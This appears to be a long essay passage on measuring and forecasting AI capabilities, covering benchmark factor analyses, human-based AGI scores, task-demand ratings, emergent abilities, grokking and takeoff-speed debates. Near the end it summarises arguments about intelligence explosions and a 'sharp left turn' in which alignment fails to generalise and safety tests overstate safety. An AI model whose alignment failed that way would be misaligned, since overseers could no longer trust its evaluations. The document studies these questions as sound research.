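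Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model". Unlike ordinary factor analysis, it allows for lucky guesses and then converts percentage scores into log odds, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. It also includes each model's number of parameters as an influence on its abilities, which in turn influence its scores. Two factors, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replaced the dominant one. One covered simple tasks such as counting objects and appeared even in fairly small models. The other covered sarcasm and common-sense judgments about causes. A smaller factor, accounting for 14%, covered problems with many steps and appeared mostly in the largest models, but the ordinary analysis had already found a similar one, accounting for 16%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by model size.

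In Kearns's own results, a version that used log odds but left out model size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore came almost entirely from changing the scale, not from adding size. The choice of units could change how many large factors appear in other studies too, so researchers can't settle on a list of abilities before they choose a scale.

General ability can be real even if it is linked to model size. Larger models may be better at most things, just as older children read better. Size could explain why so many abilities have risen together, and therefore when they might stop. A training method that improved mathematics but not writing, in models of the same size, would weaken the general factor.

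Kearns also tested whether the extracted abilities help predict results on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, then used the lowest 80% of scores on that task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for an earlier method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Predicting from the number of parameters alone gave a much larger error of 3.56, so scores on other tasks contained a lot of useful information missing from the parameter count.

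The model would be hard to extend to very different systems. Kearns's data covers only language models of broadly similar design, so parameter count means roughly the same thing across them. It would mean something else for a team of a thousand agents, or for a system that keeps most of its knowledge in an outside database. Leading companies also rarely publish parameter counts.

### Axes borrowed from people

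Researchers can avoid recalculating the axes for every generation of models by fixing them in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) takes its axes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities based on a century of factor analyses. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the paper. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and divides these abilities into ten areas worth 10% each.

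| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

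These axes don't disappear when all models are equally good or bad at something. Both models score zero for storing long-term memories. A factor analysis of the two would therefore have no axis for this ability, but the table still shows the weakness. The tests are descriptions of tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so anyone can apply them to a new kind of system with the best materials available at the time.

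A system's total score is much less informative than its separate scores on the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights would be reasonable. They point out that a system could score 90% overall while being unable to store any new memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

The score's main limit for systems that go beyond human ability is its ceiling. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so later models can't score higher in that area, even though they have solved open research problems. The ceiling is deliberate, because the paper defines human-level AI, not superintelligence. The score could show that a system had reached the level of a well-educated adult, but not how far it had passed that level.

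The list may also have gaps for the same reason that factor analyses of language models do. Psychologists built it by studying differences between people, so it could be missing abilities that almost everyone has. For example, nearly every adult can distinguish their manager's instructions from instructions printed on a leaflet, so there is no reason for an intelligence test to measure this. A language model that reads both as text may confuse them.

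A different kind of machine could also use other means to do what people do with a given ability. Today's models can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading large amounts of text each time or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses, since rereading everything takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that take weeks. That objection is fair for current systems, but if a future system could do a year's work from written notes, its low memory score would reflect how it worked rather than what it could achieve.

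The ADeLe Team describes Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework as similar but better grounded. This framework also measures progress towards AGI with a list of cognitive abilities, but divides them differently. The team objects that both frameworks lack general scales for how much of each ability a task requires. Without such scales, it argues, a profile can't explain or predict success on new tasks very well.

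### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Applying axes from human tests to language models requires measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in both populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human tests have not met this condition for language models. They compare the problem to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may produce a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

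Their worked example uses a personality test that asks people how much they agree with statements about themselves. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in the answers. When the researchers gave the test to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained only 6%. They also had to drop 18 of the test's 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

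This is good evidence against giving GPT-4 a human personality score, but weaker evidence about tests of ability. The example compares differences between hundreds of people with random variation in the answers of a single model. Personality tests also have no right answers, unlike tests of ability. Ilić and Gignac's result is more relevant, because their tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge did not form the four groups that the theory of human abilities predicted. However, most of those tests were AI benchmarks that they had matched to human abilities by judgment.

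Sühr and colleagues also doubt that a benchmark measures the same thing in different language models. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a simple average counts law almost six times as much. Training a model on more legal text could raise its score, but it would be odd to call the model more intelligent in general. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably. When other researchers rebuilt two well-known sets of test images, the accuracy of image-recognition models changed but their ranking stayed the same. But such rankings tend to be stable only among models trained on the same data, and a new kind of system would probably be trained differently.

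Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. If AGI means matching people, human abilities are the natural standard, however differently a machine is built. We can ask whether a machine can follow the plot of a film or learn a new card game even if it doesn't think as we do.

Both sides are right about different claims. The statement "this system can do the tasks that a well-educated adult can do" is about a criterion. We can check it directly by setting the tasks, and it doesn't require invariance. The statement "this system has adult-level working memory" is about a construct, and people usually make it to predict something else. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards will probably also cope well with a complicated set of instructions. We need separate evidence that the same connection holds for a language model. Olawale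 Salaudeen co-wrote both papers and presumably sees no contradiction between them.

A human-derived AGI score can still serve as a checklist for a very different system, but it may not predict abilities that weren't tested. Psychologists can test a small sample of a person's abilities and infer many others. With an unfamiliar machine, we would have to test each important ability separately.

### Rating the tasks instead

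ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", rates tasks by the abilities they demand. It covers 18 kinds of demand, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. For each, experts helped write a guide that describes low, medium and high levels. A question about an obscure chemical might demand a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might do the reverse. Because these ratings describe the question, they stay the same whichever models attempt it.

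Models then answer the rated questions, and the results show how each model's success falls as each demand rises. This gives each model a profile of 18 levels. The method compares this profile with the demands of a new problem to predict whether the model will solve it.

The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models, from early GPT-3 versions to OpenAI's o1. It measured the accuracy of the method's predictions with AUROC, the chance that the method gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the method had not seen. It fell for every model, but only by about 0.03 on average. The fall was larger for o1, the strongest reasoning model in the group, from 0.85 to 0.81.

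The ratings also help check what benchmarks measure. The team compared the demands of the questions in 14 benchmarks with the abilities those benchmarks claim to test. It gave nine of the benchmarks a validity score of 0%, and the highest score was 40%. One of the nine was called "Reasoning". A factor analyst who names an axis after the titles of the tests on it could easily be misled.

Choosing the 18 demands still took judgment. In the team's experience, the initial list matters less than one might expect, as long as researchers check which dimensions predict success for a given model and set of tasks. That is reassuring for prediction, but it also suggests that the 18 are one of several useful sets of dimensions. One of the 18, Volume, is based on how long a task would take a person and closely resembles METR's time horizon. The team reports that Volume predicts success well, but that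 adding the other dimensions improves the predictions substantially.

Of the approaches described here, ADeLe has the best chance of keeping its axes when the models change, because adding or removing a model doesn't alter the task ratings. The link between a task's demands and a model's success is less certain to hold. The 15 models tested were all language models, and the team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it developed the method in early 2025. A system that could easily do long calculations but couldn't solve simple spatial puzzles might fail for reasons that none of the 18 demands captures. The published predictions of performance on new tasks also require a model to have already answered many rated questions, so they don't cover a new system that no one has tested.

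## Are sudden jumps in capability real, or produced by the way they are scored?

While every model scores zero on a test of some ability, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the first sign of the ability may be a high score. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. Since 2022 they have argued about whether the models' abilities really jump or the scoring only makes them appear to.

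### Abilities missing from smaller models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until model size or training computation reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance. The paper collected dozens of such abilities from published results. In eight of these cases, a model saw at most a few worked examples and then had to answer a new question. The tasks included arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and the MMLU questions.

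GPT-3's arithmetic score stayed near zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA's did until 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no such change of design, so the developers' conclusion from GPT-3's flat scores was reasonable but wrong.

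The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, however. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both were more than twice its size. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and model design may explain this.

### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of score had produced many of these jumps. Their derivation starts from the scaling laws described earlier, in which loss falls smoothly as models grow. Let ℓ be a model's loss on each step of a task, such as each digit of a sum. The chance of getting one step right is then p = e^(−ℓ). If an answer has L steps, all of them must be right, and mistakes are independent, then

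P(all right) = p^L = e^(−Lℓ).

If the score counts mistakes instead, its average is L(1 − p), which falls roughly in proportion to ℓ. The table compares the two scores for a 50-step task.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of mistakes | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

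The number of mistakes falls steadily, but the last column rises from almost nothing to more than half. A small test makes the change look even sharper. On 100 such questions, a model that gets 90% of steps right would score zero about 60% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a completely correct answer earned a point, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers showed smooth improvement as the models grew. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got some answers completely right, more often than chance would explain.

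Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scores. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. The 92% figure is hard to interpret alone, because if most tasks used those two scores, most jumps would appear under them anyway. As a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in image models, for instance by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off.

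Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching can hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be right throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on those tests to the scoring cut-off. On a two-option question, a model whose probability for the right option rises from 49% to 51% goes from no points to full marks. But the average score over hundreds of questions jumps only if the model passes the cut-off on most of them at about the same model size.

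The formula for long answers doesn't fully explain sudden jumps. When model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale, longer answers move the rise in accuracy towards larger models without making it steeper. For accuracy to rise from 1% to 50%, the loss per step must fall by a factor of 6.6, however long the answer is. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, that takes a model more than 500 times larger. A sharper jump requires errors on the task itself to fall much faster than that, which the formula doesn't explain.

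### Three claims in one word

"Emergence" can mean that a score jumps, that an ability jumps, or that nobody could have predicted the jump. In Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic results, the exact-match score jumped while accuracy on individual digits rose gradually, so the ability itself did not jump. Anyone who had tracked the per-digit accuracy could have roughly predicted the exact-match score by raising that accuracy to the power of the number of digits in the answer. Predictability is a separate question from abruptness, since an ability can appear suddenly at a time people expected, and a score can change gradually in a direction nobody expected.

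A jump that comes only from the scoring can still matter a great deal. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it growing smoothly. The finer score may not matter to someone deciding whether to delegate a job. For example, a bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, even though a finer score would give credit for the other digits.

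How much the jump matters depends on how easily answers can be checked. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a model that succeeds 8% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 20 independent attempts about 80% of the time, so it is useful well before its single-attempt score is high. If only an expert can spot the mistakes, the same model is close to useless until that score rises.

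### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

Some abilities also seem to start at a threshold even when scored more finely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and mathematics word problems in both languages), every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb.

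The researchers rescored the two exam collections using the probability that each model assigned to the right option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only up to the level of guessing. A model that picks one of four options at random with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it gives each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could have the same cause.

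Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until loss fell below 2.2, then rose gradually rather than jumping. Extrapolating from the flat results would still have missed the rise. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes something similar in toy models that had to resume an interrupted sequence. Models of different sizes gained each ability at about the same loss, except that the smallest model did not fit the pattern for one ability.

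These results give some support to Pachocki's table of losses and abilities, but Du and colleagues kept the training data, tokenizer and architecture the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability even when the architecture and tokenizer change, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. Companies change their data between models, so a threshold found with one model may differ for its successor.

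### An algorithm that forms before the score moves

Grokking gives the clearest picture of what can happen inside a model before a jump. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained the networks to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 30 = 17. The main network trained on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right but failed on most others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose to almost 100%.

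Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it turns each number into a rotation around a circle, then combines the two rotations. For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. It does this at five different frequencies w, and the five waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

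The researchers then measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training using only those five frequencies. By this measure, the method developed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the error on new pairs hardly changed. That error fell only in the next stage, as a penalty on large weights removed the network's memorised answers.

The error on new pairs is a smooth score, yet it stayed flat while the method formed, so giving partial credit would not have revealed this progress. Performance on new pairs really did change abruptly, although the method behind it had formed gradually.

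But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. Their network saw a small set of examples thousands of times, and the long delay disappeared with enough data. Grokking may therefore be a poor model of how large language models learn.

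### Luck between training runs

Charts of emergence usually show only one training run at each model size. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so two runs with the same design and data produce different models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, depending on whether the models could add the longer numbers. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

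Suppose the chance that a model learns a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. If a company trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. That looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes, although the chance rose in equal steps. By chance, the company might instead see the skill appear early, disappear and return.

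The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a smooth score based on loss, so a cut-off in the scoring did not create them. The researchers did find a real threshold, but it was well below the apparent one. Highly successful runs appeared only in models with at least three layers, and most runs succeeded only in larger models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) likewise describes a retrieval task that transformers with too few layers cannot solve.

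Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model and retrained it 80 times on text that included some MMLU questions, which avoided repeatedly training a model from scratch. With one mixture of MMLU questions and other text, some of the resulting models gave valid multiple-choice answers and others scored near zero. A version three times larger gave valid answers in all 80 runs. The models differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, so this is weak evidence that reasoning in the largest models varies as much.

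Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task the model had to recognize a repeating pattern and supply the next number. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some runs of the smaller models never did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average. In the runs they examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

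In this case, the model's ability jumped along with its score. The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to use, a selection made by parts of the transformer called attention heads. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version just after the jump into the version from just before it, and this recovered most of the missing performance.

However, each of the main tests used a single example, and the timing varied slightly between examples. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that language consists of many small sub-skills, and that larger models learn more of them. If models learned each sub-skill suddenly but at different times, the average over hundreds of sub-skills would rise smoothly. A steady rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index is therefore not evidence against jumps in particular abilities.

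### How often does a task follow a smooth law?

The usual formulas for predicting task scores from loss fail more often than they work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. Sudden jumps, or breakthroughs, were one of five irregular patterns among the remaining 28 tasks. In the other four, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, were noisy or showed no trend.

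Some of the irregularity came from how the studies were set up. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one study because the models studied covered too narrow a range of losses. On another test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether loss was measured on web pages or program code.

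More flexible methods predict better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of open models to predict how accuracy would develop on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws, and it worked on model families it had not been trained on. But a low average error is weak evidence that a method can predict jumps. If a model's score on a test stays at 25% for a year and then jumps to 70%, a forecaster who predicts "no change" every month will be wrong only in the month of the jump.

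Smoother scores also make results easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment called DataDecide, which used small models to choose between training datasets for larger ones. Scores based on probabilities made results on five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the larger models' computation. Choosing a dataset only requires ranking the options correctly, which is easier than predicting how capable a model will be. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from later work that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

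### What it takes to see a jump coming

The best demonstration so far that the emergence of a capability can be forecast is Howe (2026), *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting points. They learned to continue a repeated pattern between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, an attention head that looks at the previous token formed first. The step at which this head reached a set strength came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and it ranked the runs almost perfectly by when that would happen. Training loss ranked them equally well, but with only 50 steps' warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on 20 new runs, half with a wider model and half with a different artificial language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window.

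False alarms were harder to avoid. Howe created an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. In ten runs where the models could not learn the ability, the rule gave a false alarm every time. The false alarms stopped when Howe changed the rule to also require an early improvement in the model's behaviour. A warning system tested only on models that later gained the ability could therefore be much less reliable than it looks.

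Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way to the jump. If that proportion held for a large model that gained an ability on day 50 of training, its developer would have about eight days' notice. Nobody has shown that it holds for large models, and the method requires researchers to know an ability's precursor in advance.

Researchers don't know the precursor of most abilities, but they can still improve the tests. A framework needs a score that gives credit for partial success, alongside the all-or-nothing score that matters to users. In the 50-step example, a model that gets 80% of steps right would need about 70,000 questions to produce one fully correct answer on average. Grading the individual steps of 100 questions would show the 80% clearly. METR's time horizon partly avoids the problem. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, halving that risk roughly doubles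 the horizon, so if errors keep halving at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at about the same intervals.

Forecasts also need to allow for random variation between training runs. Developers don't train a frontier model ten times to see how the results vary, so they would have to study the variation in small models and state the chance that the next large one will have an ability. If the likely outcomes are near-complete success and near-complete failure, "a 30% chance of solving nearly all of these problems" is a better forecast than "a score of 30%".

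These methods don't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test, because giving partial credit requires a task, and looking for precursors requires knowing which ability they lead to. As a partial remedy, Wei and colleagues suggest treating the tasks that every current model fails as the prime candidates for the next jump. These tasks don't separate today's models, but they are easy to keep and may be the first to show a change.

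## What are the arguments for and against a sharp break on the way to AGI?

A jump in one narrow ability barely changes an average over hundreds of abilities. Some researchers expect a much larger break, in which AI's general capability departs from its earlier trend. They and their critics have argued for well over a decade about this "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger systems. The break could be a fast rise, a jump in level or a change in kind, and each would create a different problem for a measurement framework.

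A fast rise can be continuous at every point. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than its neighbours. It describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would go from doing 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to doing all of them in about three years.

With a rise like that, models would saturate benchmarks faster. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models' scores climb from 10% to 90% as their index score rises by 44 points, which takes about three years at 14 points a year. If progress were ten times as fast, the same climb would take less than four months, and evaluators would need three new benchmarks a year to keep up.

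A jump in the level of ability would leave no models in between to connect the old tests with harder ones. The developer might fill the gap with smaller versions of the new model, or with copies saved partway through training, unless ability jumped between those too.

A change in kind can make a single measure inadequate even when progress is no faster than usual. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried a 98-word message in 16 hours in 1858. The fastest ships took over a week, but the cable was so slow that a ship would still have been quicker for messages of more than about 1,400 words. When ships carried all messages, a long letter travelled as fast as a short one, so a single measure of message speed was enough. After the telegraph, message speed depended on the length of the message.

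### The case for a break

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, set out one argument about the returns from using intelligence to make more intelligence in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Suppose each improvement in AI's ability to do AI research leads to r further improvements of the same size. If r is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the first. For any r below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), which is 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, and once r reaches 1 the total has no limit.

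Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a published chat, where Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, they grow to 22 billion. Because such a small change in the factor makes so large a difference, a capability scale could be accurate below the threshold and still give little warning of what happens above it.

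AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that such a loop would produce a fast rise rather than a strict jump, since each step is only a little faster than the one before. Diminishing returns could also keep r below 1 as the easy ideas run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

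Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can produce a jump comes from evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery, yet have far less than 10% of our effect on the world. A few genetic changes, useful at the time for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, produced brains that could later build nuclear plants. On this view, some small design changes open up many abilities at once, and AI developers could come across one.

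Nate Soares expects something similar, which he calls a "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that AI systems will begin to work very well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment, roughly the good behaviour that developers have trained into them, won't carry over. Elsewhere he describes a system sliding into a "capabilities well", meaning that a system close enough to general ability would tend to acquire it. A framework for measuring capability would then have to handle a jump and a change in kind at the same time, and safety tests based on familiar situations would make systems look safer than they are.

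A sharp break could also come if general intelligence depends on a fairly simple idea that nobody has had yet, since finding it could bring enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts considers this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps. It also discusses how uneven skills could produce a break. A driverless car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. The first system able to replace people in general could likewise start out superhuman at many things.

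Some algorithms help more as training runs get larger. Suppose a new method saves no computation in a small run, half in a run 100 times larger and nine tenths in a run 10,000 times larger. Researchers who tried it only on small runs would discard it, and a trend fitted to small runs would miss its effect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements in pretraining were of this type. It treats this finding as only weak evidence that past trends mislead, and says the finding could support either side of the argument about an intelligence explosion. If the best ideas work only in huge runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers might never find them.

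### The case against

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* starts from the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent one that already transforms the world. Investors have a reason to fund this earlier AI. If it is worth raising a sum of money to build an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to build an AI that could merely transform it.

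Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards, since doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% when he wrote. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

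He answers the argument from chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution didn't select them for usefulness. AI developers do want usefulness, so if generality helps, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. Yudkowsky replies that this shows only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not what its growth curve would look like. He also objects that 95% of the technology may not produce even 10% of the impact, giving the example that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

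Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker AI will come before a stronger one, but thinks the gap could be five days instead of five years. For measurement, the length of that gap matters more than whether progress is continuous. A weaker model helps calibrate a scale only if evaluators can test it before the stronger one replaces it.

Shortages of computation could also slow a takeoff. If researchers spend a fraction f of their time waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, AI can speed up progress by a factor of at most 1/f, which is twofold if they wait half the time and tenfold if they wait a tenth of it. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate the world.

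### How often other technologies have jumped

Arguments about how technology "usually" progresses need historical evidence. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for technologies that might have jumped, chose ways to measure them and collected historical data. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years early it came compared with the previous trend. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years.

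Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. The researchers found that 63 events caused 88 jumps. Many of these jumps were in trends too noisy or short to show a clear break. Only ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile, caused a jump of at least 100 years that the researchers judged to be a clear break.

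AI Impacts found a large and clear jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The researchers treat this share as a rough upper limit because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

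The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve researchers fit. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Some jumps were predictable from other measures. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about the speed of an ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop flight in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone tracking the range and speed of planes separately could have predicted the jump.

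Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart. AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on just two years of earlier results.

Ten years is a very high threshold for today's AI, however. The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, so a single model would have to raise it by 140 points to qualify. Even the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss doesn't qualify, because it amounted to only about five years of progress at the earlier rate and was spread over nine months and several models. A two-year jump would be too small to count in the survey but still large enough to exhaust many current benchmarks.

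Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. This may be the survey's most useful finding for a fitted scale, though she calls it a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, researchers who see a jump should also stop relying on the slope fitted before it.

### What 2025 and 2026 can test

Neither camp made precise forecasts for these two years, but their arguments do suggest what to look for.

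| Argument | What it should have predicted for 2025–26 | What it implies for a scale fitted today |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvested intelligence | AI speeds up AI research, and the effect grows | It works until the loop takes hold, then runs out of tests |
| A missing ingredient, or abilities that generalise together | A new method improves many abilities at once | A good fit to past models says little about the next kind |
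| A worse version comes first | Weak forms of an ability appear well before strong ones | Evaluators can extend it one model at a time |
| Bottlenecks | Extra research labour brings much smaller gains in progress | The past pace stays a fair guide while computation grows as before |

Steady progress so far can't show whether a sharp break is coming, because Yudkowsky expects one to follow a period that looks smooth. He even expected world output to stay on trend until the break.

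Reasoning models are the closest example so far of a missing ingredient. On Epoch's index, the step from GPT-4o to o1 equalled nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that developers first got the method working on school mathematics and simple programming, and that it then proved useful in many other fields. But GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, so a weaker version had come first, as Christiano would expect. The gain was also modest enough for the index to keep working, and growth was faster afterwards, as Grace's pattern would suggest.

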